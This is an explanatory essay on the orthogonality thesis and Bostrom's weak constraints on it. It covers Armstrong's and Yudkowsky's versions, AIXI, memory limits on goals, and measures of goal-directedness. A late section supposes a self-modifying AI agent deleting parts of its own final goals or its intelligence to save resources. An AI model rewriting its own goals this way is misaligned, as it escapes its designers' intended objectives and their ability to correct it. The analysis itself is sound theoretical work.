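# Weak constraints on the orthogonality thesis: limits on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence

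## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what exceptions does it allow?

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary more or less independently. A mind far more capable than any human could devote itself to counting grains of sand as coherently as to human welfare. The thesis matters mainly because it implies that we can't assume a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In the same passage, he mentioned "some weak constraints" on this independence and gave three examples.

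The thesis depends heavily on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not those ends are sensible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog commentary, compares this with how economists talk about rationality. Some philosophers would call a person irrational for wanting above all to count the world's blades of grass, while an economist asks only whether the person's preferences are consistent and whether the actions follow from them. Bostrom's notion adds to the economist's a great deal of competence at achieving one's goals.

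Bostrom borrows a more extreme case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which don't matter to him at all until that Tuesday arrives. He would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his preference, and that is all Bostrom means by intelligence in the thesis. He gives a similar answer to the idea that moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, which is that an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

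The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Instrumental goals are those it pursues as a means to something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an intelligent agent whose only final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It would want steel and knowledge of metallurgy, but only because they help it make paperclips. Since the same means serve many final goals, two agents with no final goals in common may behave alike for a long time.

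It is hard to tell from outside what an agent's goals are. *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis by Bostrom's colleague Armstrong, offers an informal test. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals. The test is rough, since an ice-cream seller who only wants money also passes it, but it applies to neural networks as well as to programs with a goal written into them.

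Bostrom pictures the thesis as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. Goals have no natural order, so their positions along the axis are arbitrary. The thesis means that the graph has no large empty regions. Bostrom writes that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ..."

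### Bostrom's exceptions

The thesis allows for three possible exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. An agent may only count as having a motivation if it steers the agent's decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, a mind that can rewrite itself may not keep its initial combination of intelligence and goals. For example, an intelligent mind with an "urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long.

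Bostrom qualifies each of these exceptions with "might" or "may", and he opens the list with "for instance", so he does not claim that it is complete. The demands on memory and processing would rule out only agents with low intelligence and elaborate goals, which matters little to someone worried about very intelligent machines. The desire to be stupid does affect the intelligent end of the range, but only over time. An intelligent agent can have that desire, but it would not stay intelligent.

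Two years later Bostrom reworked the passage for his book *Superintelligence*, though the thesis itself hardly changed. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post by a sceptical reader, prints the two versions one after the other. The book drops the phrase "weak constraints" and says only that "some qualifications could be added to this picture". In 2012 Bostrom used memory to explain why a simple system could not have complex motivations. In the book he gives no reason for that limit, and he lists memory with processing power and intelligence among the things an agent needs if its motivations are to steer its decisions. This makes the first two exceptions look like one, a limit on what an agent's machinery can support, with self-modification as the other.

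*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* calls the new wording an improvement but argues that Bostrom concedes too much to keep his conclusion. Limited memory rules out countless goals that an agent could never comprehend, and logic and physics prevent countless self-undermining goals from surviving. The post argues that qualifications on this scale defeat the basic point rather than merely obscure it.

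A finite agent can explicitly represent only finitely many goals, which leaves out infinitely many others. This would refute the orthogonality thesis if the thesis said that each agent could have any goal. The objection mostly fails if the thesis says that for each goal, some intelligent agent could have it, because a goal too large for one agent may fit in a larger one. Bostrom's wording covers any level of intelligence, so it does claim too much about the least intelligent agents. But his argument depends on highly intelligent agents, and limited memory rules out much less for them. The objection about self-undermining goals is harder to dismiss, because making an agent larger does not stop a goal from undermining itself.

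### What "more or less" and "in principle" give away

The orthogonality thesis allows exceptions through the phrase "more or less", which it uses twice. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, take the repetition to mean that Bostrom was describing what we should typically expect to be possible, not an infallible principle. So a single strange goal that no intelligent agent could hold would not refute the thesis. A critic would need a wide class of such goals, or at least a class that somebody has reason to care about. Bostrom does not say how wide the class must be.

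The phrase "in principle" weakens the claim more. Bostrom explains in a footnote that nearly every combination is logically possible, but that this does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay critical of orthogonality, calls this phrase the main ambiguity, because an agent might exist in the mathematical sense for every pairing even if some pairings are far more natural and likely than others.

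Bostrom evidently agreed that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more likely than others. A page before stating the thesis, he remarked that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, than one with human-like values. This remark is about how easy an agent is to build, so it doesn't conflict with the thesis, which is about which agents are possible.

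The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it could still be true if ninety-nine out of a hundred superintelligences turned out kind, as long as an unkind one was possible. People who know "orthogonal" from statistics tend to read it as "uncorrelated", but the thesis does not imply that a system's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals, or that a benevolent superintelligence would be a fluke. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a suitably modest version: training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. Armstrong likewise says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning. Actual AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, and those teams will aim at a narrow part of the space of goals.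 Arguments about which minds are possible cannot settle how often they will hit it.

### Three claims under one name

Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and narrows it to a version he thinks is defensible. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, whether directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or through other people's wishes about it. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple any agent that holds them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. He argues only that the remaining combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that an agent could move freely from one to another. Because an agent can always be made less intelligent, he concentrates on highly intelligent agents.

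Armstrong's restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. The goal need not be achievable. For example, an agent could set out to disprove a basic law of logic, and would soon be trying to show that logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Armstrong defends an even weaker claim about machines that people could build, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their goals.

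Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, split the thesis differently in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. His plain form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist pursuing any kind of goal. It requires only "at least one possible agent" for each goal, so particular designs may well be limited to certain goals. His strong form adds that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

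The strong form of the thesis says that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as the same mind would be if it were paid to make them. Suppose, for example, that aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for plans that yield a lot. They would still take care to eat, and they would fund research that helped them make more.

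The strong form would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this made it less intelligent. It would also be false if staying committed to paperclips were harder than staying committed to kindness, since Arbital counts only the search for outward actions as part of a goal's own difficulty. Some goals are infeasible for any agent, such as making a certain cryptographic hash of the state of the universe come out as zero. These do not count against the strong form, because an agent paid to pursue them would fail too.

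*The Obliqueness Thesis*, which rejects the strong form, turns it into something closer to a formula by measuring complexity as length of program code:

length(agent) ≈ length(its intelligence) + length(its goal) + a constant

If some goals fit a given kind of mind much better than others, the sum does not hold, because an agent with a well-fitting goal can reuse code it already has.

Miller and colleagues draw a third distinction, based on the agent's environment. In their weak form, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in some environments. In their strong form, the two are compatible in any given environment. An agent far more powerful than everything around it can have whatever goals it likes, but one that has to bargain with powerful neighbours may do better by its own standards if it changes its goals. Miller and colleagues offer such cases as counterexamples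 to the strong form only.

"Strong orthogonality" therefore has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Yudkowsky's is about the cost of having a goal, and the one in Miller and colleagues is about whether a goal survives its surroundings. A paperclip maximiser might run as efficiently as any other agent and still rewrite its goal under pressure from rivals, which would hurt the second and leave the first alone. Plainer names avoid the muddle:

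- The **existence claim** is the plain form: for a given goal, some possible agent of high intelligence pursues it. Armstrong's restricted thesis is a careful version of it, and the weak form in Miller and colleagues comes to nearly the same thing, since any agent that exists must exist in some environment.
- The **no-extra-cost claim** is Yudkowsky's strong form.
- The **any-environment claim** is the strong form of Miller and colleagues.

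### Armstrong's argument for the existence claim

Some agents have a separate component that specifies their goal. For example, a programmer might write a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers) for an agent to maximise. Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for such agents, since the programmer could have written a different function. Neural networks and human beings have no such component, so he needs an argument that covers more than one kind of design.

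He begins at the theoretical extreme with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as an optimal learner for an unknown environment. AIXI treats every computable rule for how the world might behave and hand out rewards as a hypothesis. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and the weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses the rule. As observations come in AIXI updates the weights, and it always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In symbols it maximises

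Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is a way of behaving, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) spells out what "optimal" means here. AIXI does not do best in every single environment, but no other agent does better on this weighted average.

AIXI's formula doesn't depend on what the rewards are for. So, Armstrong says, if AIXI is rewarded when the world moves towards a goal, it will pursue that goal with the greatest possible intelligence, and this holds for any goal whose achievement can be measured.

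This is less general than it sounds, because an agent that wants reward does not necessarily want the thing the reward was meant to track. According to Arbital, AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can care only about functions of its sensory data, and would not be easy to redesign to care about, for example, large diamonds in the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, widen AIXI's choice of goals by replacing the reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists for each such function. "Continuous" means, roughly, that a long enough stretch of the history determines the utility to within any given margin.

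Outside that class, a best policy may not exist. For example, if an agent wants to press a button exactly once, the later the better, then the day after any day it picks would be better, but never pressing scores nothing. This gap is mild for the existence claim, since the agent could still press very late and do very well. The larger gap is between a history of observations and the world itself. Armstrong's other example avoids this gap by imagining a vast computer outside the universe that calculates the future course of events and advises an obedient agent inside. Such an adviser could serve a goal about diamonds as readily as one about rewards.

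Neither of these could exist. *From AGI to ASI* notes that AIXI is not even computable. Armstrong therefore imagines asking a being like AIXI to design an AI that could run in our world and would pursue some goal G. If the being succeeds, the AI it designs is a possible real-world agent, even though the designer is not. Anyone who denies the thesis for G must then claim that such a designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and every incentive would fail, and that no course of training or evolution could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary. He admits that they all follow from a single claim, that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist, so they show how strong that claim is but are not separate pieces of evidence against it. A critic who says that no intelligent agent could pursue paperclips still has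 to explain what would stop a determined designer from building such an agent.

The argument establishes much less about efficiency. The imagined designer produces the best possible agent for G, but that agent might be slower or need more memory than the best possible agent for some other goal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the comments on Arbital. He thought that orthogonality probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power, but that this "doesn't speak to efficiency".

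Yudkowsky had proposed that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equal technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the test required only 50 per cent efficiency. The article's reply to such doubts is that theorists have already specified goal-neutral agents that can reason about themselves, though these need enormous amounts of computation, and that nobody has given a reason why more efficient versions should exist for kind goals but not for paperclips. This puts the burden of proof on critics, but it does not show that both goals would require the same amount of computation.

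Armstrong has one argument that addresses the extra resources an agent might need to pursue a particular goal. Suppose someone could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would follow from different decisions, and attach it to an AI of human-level ability that has goal G. The AI asks what each option would lead to and takes the one that best serves G, so the combination is a superintelligent agent with that goal. Beyond the oracle, it needs only the resources to run the human-level AI and the time to ask the questions. The argument is good if superintelligent prediction can be built in a form that anyone can use for any goal. Christiano worried that it might not be, and that adapting machinery built around sensory feedback to other goals might take a constant fraction of an agent's resources.

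Armstrong also separates two ways in which the thesis could fail for machines that humans build. "Convergence" means that every superintelligence humans design ends up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" means that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. His case against convergence is strong, because convergence would require almost every designer to fail to give a machine the goal they intended, even designers who saw the danger and fought it. He says the same reasoning works less well against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some types of goal are out of reach. A weak constraint on what people can build is usually a small case of incompleteness, so the best argument for the thesis is weakest against such constraints.

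### Four kinds of limit

Proposed limits can affect a pairing of intelligence and goal in four ways. A limit may make the pairing impossible, as when an agent has too little storage to hold a goal that would fill five planets. It may make the pairing unstable, so that the agent exists but then loses either the goal or the intelligence. It may make the pairing inefficient, so that the agent keeps both but uses computing power or memory that an agent with another goal would save. Or it may leave the pairing possible but improbable, because evolution and engineers seldom produce it. The three claims are vulnerable to these limits to different degrees.

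| The limit makes the pairing | Existence claim | No-extra-cost claim | Any-environment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible | false, if the excluded goals are many | false, if the goals themselves are tractable | false, if the excluded goals are many |
| unstable | survives | false, if other goals are easier to keep | false, if some environment dislodges a wide range of goals |
| costly | survives, unless the cost rules out high intelligence | false | false only where rivals make the cost fatal |
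| improbable | survives | survives | survives |

The existence claim holds even if an agent's goal is unstable because, as Armstrong said, it concerns only what can exist at a given moment. An agent that holds its goal for a microsecond satisfies the claim but is of little interest. It seems fair to require that an agent keep its goal long enough to act on it. If that is impossible for a wide range of goals, the existence claim is still true but nearly trivial.

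The kinds also overlap. Needing slightly more resources is harmless to an agent with no rivals, but among close competitors it may decide which agents survive. It can also make an agent less likely to arise. For example, if an agent with a certain goal needs longer code, a search that favours short programs will find it less often. In that case, the agent is rare because of its extra requirements, which already make the claim of no extra resources false.

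So whether a constraint is weak depends on which claim it is compared with. A five per cent loss of efficiency for every goal except one would barely weaken the existence claim, but it would make the no-extra-difficulty claim, read strictly, false. If some goals are merely improbable, that contradicts none of the three claims, but it may be the limit that matters most to someone trying to predict which goals the next powerful system will have.

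## Can a simple system have a complicated goal?

Bostrom's first two exceptions arise because an agent has to store its goal and use it to make decisions. A complicated goal may take more memory or processing than a simple one, but these demands have less to do with intelligence than Bostrom's wording suggests.

### How much memory a goal takes

A bit has two possible values, so a memory of n bits can be in 2^n different states. If an agent's goal depends only on those n bits, the agent's design allows at most 2^n goals, however clever the design is. With ten bits, the limit is 1,024 goals.

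Suppose an agent describes outcomes by 20 yes/no features, such as whether the heating is on, whether the window is open and whether the cat has eaten. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible outcomes. Its goal is a ranking of them all from best to worst, with no ties and (a separate requirement) no circles. The number of possible rankings is 1,048,576 × 1,048,575 × ... × 1, and picking out one of them takes

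log₂(1,048,576!) ≈ 19.5 million bits,

or about 2.4 megabytes. Now suppose instead that the agent gives each feature a weight of 8 bits, and scores an outcome by adding up the weights of the features it has. That takes 20 × 8 = 160 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

Compact schemes save space by giving up nearly all the possible rankings. With simple weights, the agent can't prefer the window open when the heating is off and shut when it is on, because an open window adds the same amount to the score either way. A CP-net, which is a list of conditional preferences such as "if the heating is on, I prefer the window shut, other things being equal", can express this and still takes little space. But there are so many possible rankings that no scheme can represent all of them compactly, as noted in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018), a computer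 science paper on combining several agents' preferences.

The usual measure of a goal's complexity is its description length, the length of the shortest program that computes it. (Section 1 used the same quantity to weight AIXI's hypotheses.) For a ranking, the program would take two outcomes and output the better one. The weighted goal has a short description, but an arbitrary ranking almost never does. Fewer than one in a million rankings can be shortened by even 21 bits from the full 19.5 million, because there are far fewer short programs than rankings. Changing the programming language changes the description length by at most the length of a translator between the languages, which matters a lot for goals with short descriptions and hardly at all for those with enormous ones.

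A system can have a lot of memory and little intelligence. A program of a few lines could store the whole table of 1,048,576 ranks, receive two outcomes at a time and always pick the higher-ranked one. It couldn't plan or predict anything, yet a goal of 19.5 million bits would determine every choice it made. So a very unintelligent system can have a very complex goal if somebody gives it enough memory and does its predicting for it. Bostrom said only that this "might be impossible", and his reason was that such a system might lack the memory. The exception is therefore safer as a claim about systems with little memory than about unintelligent systems in general.

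Tables quickly become too large to store as features are added, though. With 300 features there are about 2 × 10^90 outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Extra memory helps very little, since a million times as much would take the agent from 20 features to about 39. The real world has far more than 300 features, so any agent that cares about it, whether a toy program or a superintelligence, needs a goal with a compact description.

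### Goals that point to something else

An agent's goal can be short if it refers to something outside the agent. Bostrom's example, quoted in a blog summary of his book, *Superintelligence* (2020), is an AI with the final goal "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." That sentence has 65 characters, however long the document in the envelope is. The AI doesn't know at first what the document contains, but it can assign probabilities to hypotheses about it.

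This saves memory but requires considerable intelligence. The AI needs to know what envelopes and values are. It also has to guess what the document might say, work out what each version would recommend, and weigh the recommendations. If it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the document says "paperclips" and a 25 per cent chance that it says "staples", it might build a machine that can make either, or open the envelope first. The table-reading program, which has a great deal of memory and almost no intelligence, could do none of this.

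Pointing also helps with one of Armstrong's two limiting cases, the goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. An agent the size of a car could carry the address of a five-planet library that holds the description. But if it has to read much of the library before each decision, it faces his other case, the goal that takes twenty years to check. The agent could carry a rough summary and visit the library only for its biggest decisions. That works well only if the goal has a good summary, and an arbitrary goal doesn't have one.

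A goal that fits easily in memory can still be very slow to use. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) shows that working out which of two outcomes ranks higher under a CP-net is PSPACE-complete in general. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time. It is hard because the answer may depend on a very long chain of small improvements leading from one outcome to the other. A few pages of conditional preferences could therefore, in bad cases, take impractically long to use, so the length of a goal's description doesn't measure the computation needed to apply it.

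A goal can direct an intelligent agent even if only one part of the agent tracks it. Armstrong imagines an AI made of two parts, which he compares to a person with a gun and a hostage. One part does all the planning and cares mainly about its own survival. The other part, which holds the gun, measures progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the planner if there isn't any. This second part "need not be particularly intelligent", since it only has to tell whether things are going well. The design would work for any goal that is easy to check, however hard it is to achieve, but not for one that takes twenty years to check.

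### What the agent has to understand

The goal "make paperclips" can be this short only because the reader already knows what a paperclip is. An agent without the concepts of metal, shape and paper would need a description that supplied them. The relevant measure is therefore how much length a goal adds to what the agent already knows. An agent that understands a lot about the world can take on many goals with little added description, because it already needs most of that understanding for planning.

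Intelligence matters here because an agent can prefer one outcome to another only if the two differ in its world-model (its internal picture of how things are and how they change). A thermostat registers only the temperature, so it can't distinguish a fair election from a rigged one, and therefore can't want elections to be fair. Attaching a large memory to it wouldn't help. The table-reading program avoided this problem only because somebody else had already sorted the world into 20 features.

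*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the link between goals and understanding. It measures an agent's competence by the greatest depth of goal it can handle, which is roughly how many steps the goal strings together, and by a failure rate, which limits how far the agent's chance of success falls below that of the best possible agent. The paper proves that an agent which meets such a standard across a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that deeper goals or a lower failure rate require a more accurate model. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works inside. But it applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals on request, so a specialist may get by with much less, as a thermostat does. It also covers only how well an agent achieves its goals, so an agent with a poor model of the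 world may still have an ambitious goal and pursue it badly.

### When a stored goal counts as the agent's own

Suppose a chess program shares a disk with a text file that reads "lose every game". The program never opens the file, and it plays to win. Losing isn't its goal, even though the instruction is on the disk and makes sense in chess. If the program read the file before each move and played accordingly, losing would be its goal. We could tell the two cases apart by editing the file and seeing whether the program plays differently. Bostrom requires much the same thing when he says a goal must be "functionally integrated" with an agent's decisions.

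Some systems fall in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to assess such systems, describes a scale on which Chiappetta and Mahari rate how far an AI has a stable purpose. The lowest level is for systems that react without any representation of a goal. The second is for systems that can restate their goal but are easy to redirect, and the third is for those that keep their goal within a single context or over a short period. A chatbot that recites its instructions perfectly but abandons them at the first distraction would be on the second level. It comes closer to having a goal than the chess program with its unread file, but it would be generous to say that it has the goal it recites.

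Philosophers disagree about what makes something a goal. On the functional-role account, a goal is an internal state that, together with the agent's beliefs, causes the actions that the agent expects to bring the goal about. On Daniel Dennett's account, we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour, whether or not we find anything inside it that corresponds to them. He calls this way of explaining a system the intentional stance.

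Armstrong's informal test, whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, is also a test of behaviour. It is too generous as it stands, because a marble passes it by rolling to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped. Dennett's account handles this case better, because physics is enough to predict the marble's path and attributing to it a desire to be at the bottom would add nothing to the prediction.

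MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They pick a utility function U and imagine a range of agents that pursue it with different degrees of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. Then they find the imagined agent that best predicts the real one, and ask how much better its predictions are than random guessing. For a single decision with k options this comes to

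MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k) ]

Here π is the real agent's behaviour, E is an average over what that agent does, and π_β(d | s) is the probability that the imagined agent takes option d in situation s. That probability is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d). An imagined agent with β = 0 chooses at random, one with a large β nearly always takes the best option, and one with a negative β favours options with lower expected utility under U.

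Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imagined mouse does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese has the same MEG, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

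A mouse that carried a note saying "find the cheese" and wandered about at random would score zero, so the measure has Bostrom's integration requirement built in. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. But the score depends heavily on what the researcher chooses to look at. If the utility function can be about the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, so they say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The score can also fall when a goal gets easier, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent was trying. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and agents that played perfectly scored progressively lower for reaching it. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence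 for a goal, and that an agent may have a goal without leaving much evidence of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They consider the cheese-loving mouse in a grid with no cheese, where searching looks the same as wandering, then a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and finally the mouse with a black hole in place of the cheese, which it reaches whichever way it turns. In each case, an observer can't tell from the behaviour whether the goal is there. They discuss a partial remedy, which is to measure what an agent is capable of first and then ask how fully it uses those capabilities for the goal.

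Their point about granularity is harder to deal with, and it matters more for complicated goals. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Each extra condition makes the goal longer, and the mouse's behaviour in one small grid fits every version of the goal. An observer can therefore read a very elaborate goal into a very simple system without the system storing anything. The complexity is then in the observer's description, and there is no reason to attribute it to the mouse.

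Looking inside the system can narrow the choices. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a grid. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. When it needed a key to get through a locked door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. This behaviour alone leaves it unclear whether the model had come to value keys for their own sake.

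Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are small programs designed to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This match is better evidence of a goal than behaviour or stored information alone, because the chess program's moves would not match the unread file on its disk. It would be stronger evidence still if changing the map changed the moves.

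### Is this a fact about minds or about the word "goal"?

On all of these accounts, a goal must by definition be able to affect what an agent does. If a supposed goal would never affect an agent's behaviour under any circumstances, we would say that the agent didn't have it. That half of Bostrom's second exception therefore doesn't rule out any minds, because it only excludes a way of describing them.

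The other half is a factual question about what it takes for a goal to guide decisions. The processing required has little to do with the goal's length. The table-reading program uses a goal of millions of bits with almost no processing, while a CP-net of a few pages might keep a large computer busy indefinitely. Bostrom wrote that integration would place demands on processing power "and perhaps on intelligence", and he seems right to be unsure about intelligence.

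The memory exception also depends on which account of goals one accepts. If a goal is an internal state that helps cause behaviour, storing it takes some memory. On Dennett's account, a system needn't store its goal explicitly, but the limit still applies. A system whose behaviour depends on n bits has at most 2^n ways of behaving, and so at most 2^n goals that anyone could tell apart by watching it. If we also prefer the simplest goal that predicts the behaviour well, we will never need one much more complicated than the system itself. So on Dennett's account, it is nearly true by definition that simple systems have simple goals.

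### Why an agent might delete part of its goal

An agent usually has a good reason to keep its final goals. If it changes them, its future self will work towards something else, and its present goals will probably go unfulfilled. Bostrom calls this reason goal-content integrity, and memory creates an exception to it.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives an early version of the point. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, expected that an AI able to improve itself would want to write its goals out explicitly, because goals buried in its code would be easy to damage by accident during an upgrade. But an explicit goal takes up physical storage, and if it takes up a lot, the agent might do well to delete the parts it doesn't expect to use. Omohundro thought this was "probably not so likely". Bostrom later listed it among the reasons an agent might change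 its goals, and considered the processing a goal requires as well as the storage.

Suppose that maintaining one part of a goal uses up 1 unit of value per decision, as measured by the agent's present goal, including that part. The part makes a difference in only one decision out of 10,000, where it gains the agent 5,000 units. Over 10,000 decisions, the agent loses 10,000 units by maintaining the part and gains only 5,000 from it, so it does better to delete the part.

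In general, the agent gains by deleting a part if

cost per decision > chance that it matters × what it is worth when it does.

Bostrom's wording compares the resources needed to keep the part only with the chance that it will make a difference, but the stakes matter just as much. If the part in the example were worth 50,000 units when it mattered, it would add an average of 5 units per decision, and the agent should keep it. So an agent that reasons this way wouldn't drop its concern about disasters merely because they are rare. It might also have better options than deletion, such as moving the part to less resource-intensive storage or leaving itself a short reminder to stop and think in unusual cases. Where memory is plentiful, Omohundro's doubt seems reasonable.

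An agent could also go wrong by deleting parts of its goal one at a time. Suppose it cares a great deal about a village and mildly dislikes floods. Since it prevents floods anyway, its concern for the village hardly ever changes a decision, so it deletes that concern to save space. Later it decides that a mild dislike of floods isn't worth the space either, deletes that too, and stops maintaining the dam. Each deletion seemed sensible by the agent's standards at the time, but the result is terrible by its original standards. An agent that planned far enough ahead would foresee this and keep its concern for the village, so the danger is greatest for agents that are clever enough to edit their goals but not to foresee the next edit.

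Bostrom applies similar reasoning to intelligence, which also takes resources to maintain. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that no longer needs much thought to pursue its goal could likewise have reason to become less intelligent, even though it has no objection to intelligence itself.

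A highly intelligent system can still have a complicated goal, but the combination is unstable when part of the goal takes a lot of resources to keep and seldom matters. Even after deleting that part, the agent in the example would make the same choice as before 9,999 times out of 10,000.

### Goals that are easy to hold and hard to achieve

Arbital's example of an infeasible goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's state equal zero. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any data into a 512-bit number, and nobody knows how to choose data that will produce a particular number. Any given state of the universe has about one chance in 10^154 of giving zero. The goal fits in a sentence and an agent could devote itself to it, but the agent would make no progress.

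A long goal can also be easy to achieve. Suppose the 20 features from the earlier example are 20 switches on a wall. An arbitrary ranking of their settings takes 19.5 million bits to store, but an agent that has the ranking can achieve the best possible outcome in a few seconds by flipping the right switches. So a goal's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to achieve. Only the length matters for Bostrom's memory exception.

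Contradictory goals are a stranger case. Arbital gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A utility function for this goal might assign 1 to every outcome where the number is both, and 0 to the rest. No outcome meets that condition, so they all get 0, and an agent that is certain of its arithmetic has no reason to prefer one action to another. Its MEG for that goal would be zero. One could still say that it has the goal on the functional-role account, because it would act if it ever saw a chance to achieve it.

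Armstrong's agent that tries to disprove a law of logic is a more persuasive case, because the agent has something to do. But it would look for an inconsistency only if it had some doubt that logic is consistent. The better an agent is at logic, the less such a goal is likely to affect its behaviour, and eventually there might be little reason to say it has the goal. This may be a real case of intelligence limiting which goals an agent can have, though the limit applies only to goals that nobody could achieve.

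Arbital separately sets aside goals about how the agent thinks, such as making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". It would be hard for an agent to have such a goal, even though making the paperclips would be easy.

### Do the excluded goals make the limit a strong one?

In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), Lincoln Cannon objects to Bostrom calling the constraints "weak". He argues, as he does in the later post discussed in section 1, that every agent has countless goals beyond its capacity. He admits he isn't sure he understands the requirement about integration with decisions, so he bases his case on memory and on goals that undermine themselves.

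The reply in section 1, that a bigger agent may have room for a bigger goal, works in principle but fails once the agent would have to be bigger than the universe. For arbitrary rankings, that happens with fewer than 300 features. Cannon's objection is therefore stronger than it first looks. If we simply count goals, almost none of them could belong to any physical agent, however intelligent, so Armstrong's condition that goals be "of feasible complexity" excludes nearly all of them.

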